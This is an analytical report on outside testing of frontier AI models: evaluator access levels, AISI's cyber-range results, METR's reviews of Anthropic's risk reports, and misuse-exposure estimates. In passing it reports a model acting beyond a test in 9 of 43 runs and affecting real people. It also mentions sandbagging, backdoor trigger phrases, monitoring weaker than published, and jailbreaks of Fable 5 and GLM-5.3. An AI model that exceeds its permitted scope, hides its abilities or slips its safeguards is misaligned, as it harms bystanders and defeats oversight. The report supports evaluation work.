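| Weights sent to approved people | Nothing to revoke, since users run their own copies | One recipient can make them public for good, as with LLaMA | Unlimited, and the developer can't see it |

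## How deeply can outsiders test a model under each kind of access?

Outsiders with an ordinary account can test whether a model's safeguards hold, but they learn little about what the model could do without those safeguards. Vetted users can learn somewhat more. The deepest tests depend on separate agreements between a developer and a few evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the developer usually sets the terms.

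### What a dangerous-capability test needs

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker who had got past its safeguards, so the evaluator needs a version with the safeguards off. Ideally this is a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. If the public version fails to produce attack code, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it.

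The evaluator also needs enough attempts. Suppose a model completes an attack in 1 of 50 tries. Someone who runs the test 12 times has a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At $168 a run, the median cost in a recent AISI test, 149 runs would cost about $25,000.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. Evaluators who can see those probabilities need far fewer queries to test short answers. They can learn from one query that the model would give a certain one-word answer 2% of the time, while estimating that figure to within half a percentage point by asking repeatedly takes about 3,000 queries. Seeing the probabilities doesn't help with an attack that takes hours, because the outcome depends on thousands of choices.

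Evaluators can answer some questions only by changing the model or looking inside it. A model may have a skill that ordinary prompts don't bring out, or may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own examples, often brings out such a skill. If the model still fails after fine-tuning, the evaluator has a much better reason to think it can't do the task. Reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, can also help reveal sandbagging.

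Knowing what a model was trained on helps outsiders interpret its test scores. OpenAI reports that GPT‑6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. An outsider who doesn't know what was in the training data may not realize that a second test is needed.

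Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only the obvious problems. They can run existing tests but can't design new ones, build the software that lets a model work as an agent, or repeat tests that went wrong. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

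### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these needs into three access levels. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access, so they can send requests and read the answers but can't see inside the model. AL2 adds grey-box access, a partial view of the internals, and AL3 adds white-box access, a full view.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it may be enough |
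|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Versions with and without safeguards, copies from earlier stages of training, the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, and the classifiers' responses | Also the methods behind the developer's tests and the settings of the deployed system | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
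| AL3 | Also all activations, direct access to the classifiers, and fine-tuning toward any goal the evaluator chooses | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the result |

They think companies could offer AL2 today without much risk. They acknowledge that they worked from public documents, so some evaluators may already have more access than the paper assumes.

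The next table applies the levels to the access tiers, along with two arrangements outside them.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can test | Compared with the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Open waitlist | Usually the public version, safeguards on, once admitted | Below AL1 |
| Closed beta | An unreleased version, with whatever safeguards the developer leaves on | Below AL1 unless the developer adds information and time |
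| Vetted-user program | A version with some refusals and blocks removed, often for months | Below AL1, though testers see much more of the skill |
| Rate-limited API | The public version, with automated tests up to the cap | Below AL1 |
| Organization-only sales | Whatever the contract allows | Usually below AL1, because buyers pay for use and not for inspection |
| Separate evaluator agreement | Often a version without safeguards, plus unpublished information | Varies, and can combine parts of different levels |
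| Downloadable weights | Everything inside the model, for as long as the tester likes | AL3 for the model, often below AL1 for information |

None of the five tiers reaches AL1 by itself. A vetted-user program comes closest on model access, but the developer has approved its members to defend systems and doesn't have to tell them about the training data. The GPT‑5.6 preview gave customers early access to a new model but lasted only 13 days.

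The last row means that outsiders can test the least restricted models most deeply. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box test of a closed model by outside evaluators.

### Why questions and answers are not enough

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the original case for deeper access. Its central point was that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. For example, a developer or an intruder might have trained a backdoor into the model, a hidden behavior that appears only when a request contains a particular phrase. If the phrase is any five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities, and an evaluator trying a million a second would need about three million years to test them all. Someone who can see the model's internals has a better chance of finding the phrase, because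 they can search for inputs that produce unusual activity instead of guessing.

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have information from outside the model, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) had examined what kinds of access different research requires and suggested a special interface to provide it. Such an interface can run an evaluator's analysis on the developer's servers and send back the results, so the weights never leave those servers. Shevlane had proposed something similar for researchers a year earlier.

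Some of this has since happened. Evaluators now often test models without safeguards and read the models' reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its US counterpart several versions of their classifiers, the classifiers' scores, and a list of known weaknesses. Progress on testing time has been slower. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues could find no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

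### Astra on a hardened network

AISI's tests of two OpenAI models show how much an evaluator can learn from AL1-style access, even in a few days. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated company network that the model tries to break into. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for the model to find, and its security controls were stronger. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

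| Model, safeguards off | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT‑6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

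The results are limited because the network had no security team to notice the intrusion and shut it down. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. And 12 successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even with these limits, the outcome is not reassuring, because in April the best model had completed AISI's much easier range, The Last Ones, in only 3 of 10 attempts.

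AISI also judged that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. AISI checked OpenAI's judgment with a test OpenAI hadn't designed, and such independent checks are much of the value of outside testing.

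An ordinary customer could not have run this test. GPT‑6.2 Astra's public safeguards would have stopped most of the work, and members of Daybreak Blue get the same safeguards on that model. Quotas could also have been a problem, because AISI must have done several runs at once. It tested GPT‑6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, which was too short a period to do 12 runs of this length one after another.

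AISI managed with four days, far less than 20 business days, because it had spent five months preparing a test that it could run as soon as it got the model. That works when evaluators already know what they are looking for, but it leaves little time to investigate surprises. A range that models solve on first use also can't measure how much better the next model is.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another tester, Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT‑6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the elite category. It helps to have several testers with different methods, because a reader of the AISI result alone might think GPT‑6 Astra could break into anything.

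AISI published its findings on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT‑6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but its customers had to decide without them whether to prepare for the model.

### METR reads the unpublished report

METR's recent work at Anthropic relied more on information than on testing. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks of its models and let METR read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer doesn't want) was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

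Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. The unpublished material made them more worried only about Anthropic's monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

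The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could not rule out misalignment, considered the report far from adequate for doing so with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had unusually good information but no new access to the model, and one can't replace the other. A document can reveal that a company's monitoring missed something, but the reader still depends on what the company chose to measure.

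METR's next review went deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had staff inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, doing roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

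*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports on how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report said that AI had not yet made research faster "by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was probably true, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

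Outside review can also prompt a company to search its own records more thoroughly. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in August, staff gathering material for METR found transcripts that the original search had missed, and that these contained a fourth incident.

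### Who controls what an evaluator may publish?

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed only minor wording and one point of method, not their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known that METR wrote one.

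The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and no longer has a veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. But METR's right to publish its conclusions doesn't cover the evidence for them. In the November assessment Anthropic could still remove non-public information, and according to Bot Mutiny it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

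SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it shares a research center with some AI company staff, has too few people, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but SE Gyges replies that a bank can't remove its supervisors.

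That objection is right about METR's power, since METR can't delay a release or make Anthropic hand over a document. It is less convincing about METR's usefulness, because Anthropic let METR tell the public that the company's monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR also seems to have influenced the text of Anthropic's earlier report, from February. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of that report, and expected Anthropic to change the public version along the lines discussed in the updated review. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can find errors, but it can't do much if the company no longer wants to hear about them.

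### Researchers without an agreement

Most academics and independent researchers have no such agreement, but they can apply to a researcher access program. These programs mostly pay for queries. For example, OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, which would cover about six runs of GPT‑6.2 Astra on AISI's range at the median price. The safeguards stay on for researchers using these credits, and the company chooses which projects receive them.

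A researcher who tests safeguards with an ordinary account also risks being banned, because the work looks just like misuse. Monitoring that catches someone trying hundreds of versions of a harmful request will also catch a graduate student studying how often such requests succeed. Around the end of 2023, Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was documenting how readily its image generator reproduced scenes from films. Southen had to keep opening new accounts to continue.

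*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Researchers would not need a company's invitation to qualify, but they would have to avoid harming users and report what they found under the company's disclosure rules. They could then publish.

Protecting researchers from account bans is harder than protecting them from lawsuits. A company can promise not to sue and still ban everyone who triggers a classifier. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt this kind of research from the law against bypassing digital locks. An exemption would not have restored anyone's account, and the Office refused partly because it thought the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their own services.

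A criminal could falsely claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a ban. Vouching is safer for the company but favors people backed by an institution. Appeals are open to anyone, but a researcher could lose weeks of work waiting for one. It seems best to use vouching for tests of dangerous biology and cyber skills, and appeals for less risky subjects, such as bias or copied images.

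Even a perfect safe harbor of this kind would cover only the public version, so it wouldn't bring these researchers up to AL1.

### Few expert testers or many ordinary users?

A handful of expert testers and a million ordinary users find different problems. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. Ten testers who each hold 1,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a million users having one conversation a day each will together see it about ten times a day. But those users won't test whether the model can help them break into a simulated company network, and most wouldn't recognize a dangerous answer about a virus.

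Restricting a model therefore makes it harder to evaluate as well as less convenient to use. Early users report problems that testers miss, and Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after paid testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak. But a developer that releases a model to learn from the public finds out about dangerous failures at the same time as everyone else.

A developer that hosts its model can compromise by giving evaluators the version without safeguards and everyone else the guarded one, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable. The public then tests the safeguards at scale while experts measure what the model can do without them. Rare failures of the unguarded model remain hard to find because only a few people use it.

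### Deep access without a leak

The more access an evaluator has, the more could leak. A helpful-only model would be very useful to a criminal, and so would a list of a classifier's known weaknesses. Even word probabilities can reveal a detail of a model's design that competitors would like to know. The model calculates its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible next words from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough of the scores can work out how long that list is. An evaluator that works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

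Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks with methods that other industries already use:

- accounts that expire on an agreed date and open only the material a particular evaluator needs;
- logs of who connected and what they looked at;
- interfaces that run white-box analysis while the weights stay on the developer's servers;
- supervised rooms where evaluators read sensitive documents but can't take copies away;
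- nondisclosure agreements, which deter leaks but may also keep findings from the public.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic resembles the on-site version, since METR staff work on Anthropic's hardware in its offices. The Mythos Preview leak through a contract evaluator suggests that narrow permissions matter just as much.

On-site work has drawbacks. Someone at the developer has to supervise it, evaluators abroad may find it hard to attend, and a company that can see every file an evaluator opens knows what the evaluator suspects. Cryptographic tools could let evaluators compute results on data they never see, but Charnock and colleagues say these tools are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

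A test can also do harm when nothing leaks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5, without its cyber safeguards, to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. In the four incidents that Anthropic itself discovered, a testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

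An approved user of a reduced-safeguard model intends to act on real systems and is responsible for them, but an evaluator may not know that the model is acting outside the test. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. This is an easy improvement, but evaluators can't observe how a model behaves on the real internet when they test it on a sealed network.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union has the more detailed rules. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to give evaluators of their riskiest models "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice, and they read AL1 as the minimum. The code is clearer about time, treating at least 20 business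 days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI's four days with GPT‑6.2 Astra would be short by that standard, although AISI is a British government body and the code didn't govern its test.

Signatories must normally use independent outside evaluators before release. Exceptions include models that are about as safe as one that has already been through the process, and developers that searched for qualified evaluators but couldn't find any.

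The code also contains a kind of safe harbor. After release, signatories must give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not sue or ban these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators act responsibly and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This goes further than the 2024 proposal because it covers a version the public can't use. However, the company still decides which applicants meet its published criteria.

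The United States has relied mostly on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The government's announcement didn't specify a minimum number of days or a required depth of access. The institute has had early access to some of the most restricted models. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the institute had access to Mythos Preview. The institute also tested GPT‑5.6 before general release.

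California's SB-53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model.

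## How much does restricted access lower the risk, and for how long?

Restricting access can prevent most misuse of a dangerous model, but only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. For hacking, that took less than five months in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and on August 28 the Chinese company Zhipu published the weights of a model that can also build complete attacks by itself. In the meantime, defenders found an enormous number of software flaws, but fixed only a small fraction of those in open-source software.

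### A simple estimate of exposure

A rough estimate of one tier's misuse exposure over a year multiplies five factors:

misusers who try × share admitted × share who get dangerous help × share not stopped in time × uplift

Uplift here ranges from 0, if another available tool would have helped a misuser just as much, to 1, if the misuser could get no comparable help elsewhere. The result is roughly the number of people who get the model's full help for a harmful purpose. All the numbers in this example are invented.

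| | Public version, safeguards on | Vetted version, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers who try | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share admitted | 1 | 0.05 |
| Share who get dangerous help | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Share not stopped in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uplift | 1 | 1 |
| Exposure | 10 | About 2.4 |

Anyone can open a public account, so more misusers try that route, but the safeguards stop 98% of them. Fewer misusers apply to the vetted program, which requires a passport and an employer. Of the 100 who apply, vetting turns away 95, and the other five get nearly everything they ask for.

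A developer that runs both tiers has a total exposure of about 12.4. Giving everyone the version without safeguards would raise that to 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 475, so the two tiers avoid about 97% of the exposure. But the vetted program still adds 2.4 to the exposure from the public version alone, and only the help it gives defenders justifies that increase.

The vetted tier has a higher exposure than the public tier if vetting admits more than about 21% of the misusers who apply. If it admits a share *a* of them, the vetted tier's exposure is 100 × *a* × 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5*a*, compared with 10 for the public tier.

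That margin shrinks if monitoring works less well on vetted users, as it probably does on penetration testers, whose honest work looks like an attack. If the provider stops only one in ten misusers in the vetted tier, instead of half, the break-even point falls to about 12%. A government agency that sets up a genuine company to pass vetting could also do far more harm than an ordinary fraudster. If each misuser in the vetted tier does as much harm as five ordinary ones, the break-even point falls from 21% to about 4%, which is below the 5% in the example.

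Honest members also create exposure, because someone can steal their accounts. If the program has 5,000 honest accounts and thieves take over 0.1% of them each year, that adds five intruders, as many as vetting missed, and doubles the tier's exposure to about 4.8. With 20,000 accounts and the same rate of theft, the vetted tier would be worse than the public one, even with the same vetting. Hardware security keys may therefore do as much good as background checks.

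The public tier's low exposure depends on only 2% of misusers getting dangerous help. If someone published a universal jailbreak and half the misusers got dangerous help before the developer fixed it, the tier's exposure would rise from 10 to 250. Bad vetting alone couldn't raise the vetted tier's exposure that high, since admitting all 100 misusers would bring it to only 47.5.

### Safety cases for misuse

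A developer needs better numbers than these to show that its safeguards are good enough. It also needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't cause the harm. In a red-teamed case, the model could cause it, so the developer has testers attack the safeguards to measure how well they work. Anthropic and OpenAI can't make an inability case for hacking with Mythos or Astra. The DeepMind paper says that red-team tests measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

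Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to make that connection for an imaginary developer. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one path to large-scale harm. Paid testers try to get the guarded model to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add, by trying to get around the identity checks. Other experts estimate how many people attempt this kind of harm each year and how long they persist. The expected damage is then

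risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk if the developer had released no model at all.

In this calculation, safeguards delay the misuser. Suppose a misuser needs 100 answers and could get ten a day from an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the chance of success after 40 days with the guarded model equals the chance after ten days with the unguarded one. A misuser who gives up before day 40 doesn't get all 100 answers.

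This approach is more realistic than assuming that a fixed 2% of misusers get help, because it accounts for misusers losing patience. It also subtracts what misusers could already do, so a good free alternative lowers the uplift. But it has no factor for vetting, and it counts identity checks only as an obstacle to opening a new account after a ban. A similar case for Mythos would need evidence on how many misusers vetting admits and how many members' accounts thieves take over, and no developer seems to have published either figure.

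The argument also depends on attacks being slow. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passes the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that promises to respond within one month has enough time. They define an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000. Some hacking is much faster. GPT‑6.2 Astra's quickest run through AISI's hardest simulated network took a little over five hours, and a ransomware gang has more money and experience than a novice. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open question and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

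### How quickly did others catch up?

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

The first rival models arrived sooner. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, both in April. So OpenAI was close behind Anthropic before Anthropic made its prediction. By July, TechInformed reported, four publicly available closed models had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

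Those models had safeguards, and their developers could ban people. Defenders' head start depends more on when attackers can get a similar model without such controls. Zhipu announced GLM‑5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It released them two weeks later, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM‑5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

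It is less clear that GLM‑5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and accuses it of copying US models' hacking skills, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which tracks the gap between open and closed models, puts GLM‑5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM‑5.3 was released in August, so those are the models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A possible explanation is that GLM‑5.3 compares better with rival models at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks. In Zhipu's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces, it scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8 for Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. It remained behind both at turning flaws into attacks, although its score on one such test, ExploitBench, was more than double that of the previous version, GLM‑5.2.

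Other 2026 measurements of the gap vary with the skill tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a fairly long gap of eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Months behind the best closed models | Source |
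|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 | Digital Watch |
| The best open models since January | General ability | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM‑5.2 | Single hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM‑5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM‑5.3 | Combined hacking score | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had narrowed by the middle of 2026, from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 had made in April. Early evidence came in July from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below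 the newest closed models.

If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with the hacking skills of GPT‑6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, would appear between March and June 2027. Running such a model may require expensive hardware. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM‑5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. This requirement would stop some amateurs, but a criminal group could rent a suitable server.

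An open model like this lowers the uplift of every restricted one. If uplift fell from 1 to 0.2 in the invented example, the two tiers' exposure would drop from 12.4 to about 2.5, and the exposure from giving everyone the unguarded version would drop from 475 to 95. Restriction would then prevent about 93 units of exposure a year instead of 463. The lower figures aren't good news, because they reflect misusers' ability to get much the same help from a model that nobody monitors or can withdraw. The restricted model's developer can't do much about that. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk covered certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

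### What did the delay buy?

The delay gave Anthropic two months to build the safeguards it released with Fable 5, and gave the companies in Project Glasswing time to repair their software. By May 22, about six weeks after the start, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

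Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners fixed. Companies often repair their own software quietly, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. In that part, Anthropic itself scans widely used open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the numbers of reports and patches when the dashboard launched in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

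| Open-source flaws, all levels of severity | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about 100 of these flaws a month between the two dates, while Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws waiting in November, even if no more reports came in.

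In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. And the reports were adding work for maintainers who already had too much.

The first reason no longer explains much, because by November all 1,596 of the reports from May were more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that group, 967 of the reported flaws, or 61%, would still have had no known patch. Some of those may be duplicates, flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, or flaws that were fixed without an announcement. But overwork now looks like the most important of the three reasons.

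### Why patching became the bottleneck

Claude can find a possible flaw in minutes or hours, but people then have to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the report and design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) describes a briefing that more than 250 security leaders helped shape, published days after Mythos Preview was announced. They also thought that deciding which flaws posed a real risk and fixing them in time was harder than finding them.

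Poor reports make the shortage worse. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2% of those. Maintainers received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without an independent check. Skipping this check gets reports out faster, and some maintainers ask for it, but it leaves them to do the checking.

Curl is a program that transfers data for a huge range of other software. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours in May examining five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and only one was real, with low severity. Of 34 later reports, the curl project rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

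VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws and is one of Glasswing's harshest critics, counts only 217 fixes, the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. KIberblick explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 also includes flaws for which a maintainer released a fix without replying to the report. The larger number is the better measure of safer software, though it doesn't show how many users have installed the fixes.

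VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low number could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them, which was the purpose of the project. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare these flaws with similar ones that nobody reported.

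A security fix can help attackers until it reaches users. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla sends out the update that contains it. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM‑5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. Mozilla is among the fastest at fixing the flaws Mythos finds, but its users were still exposed between the fix and the update. As open models improve, defenders will have to shorten that interval as well as find flaws sooner.

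Anthropic advises companies to use safer default settings, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed records of network activity, none of which depends on a particular patch. A hospital can do all of this without access to Mythos, but it needs time and staff, so a few months' warning could help organizations that never join a vetted program.

### Does biology offer a similar head start?

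A head start helps defenders much less in biology than in software. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in a browser, hundreds of millions of people can install the fix with almost no effort, and the AI model that found the flaw can often help write the repair. Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorized about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, a record, and manufacturers needed many more months to supply most of the world. A lead of four to seven months would have run out before the public could get these vaccines.

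Defenders also don't know which virus to prepare for. A software company can search its own code for the flaws an attacker would find, but a laboratory that designed dangerous viruses to prepare for them would be creating part of the danger.

The most useful preparations are general ones, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases, improving ventilation and storing protective equipment. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, such measures would lower either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. Most don't require a restricted AI model, so in biology the benefit of restriction comes mainly from keeping attackers away from the model while governments prepare. The programs for vetted biologists may speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but there seems to be no public record of their results comparable to Glasswing's dashboard.

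It is also unclear how long the delay would last. AISI warns that its measurements of hacking skill don't show how far behind open models are in other fields. CAISI found that GLM‑5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI compared it with. A misuser could therefore get more of these questions answered, but how much that would help depends on how good the answers are. If open models are only a few months behind in biology too, the delay will end long before governments finish preparations that take years.

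### Is the delay worth its cost to defenders?

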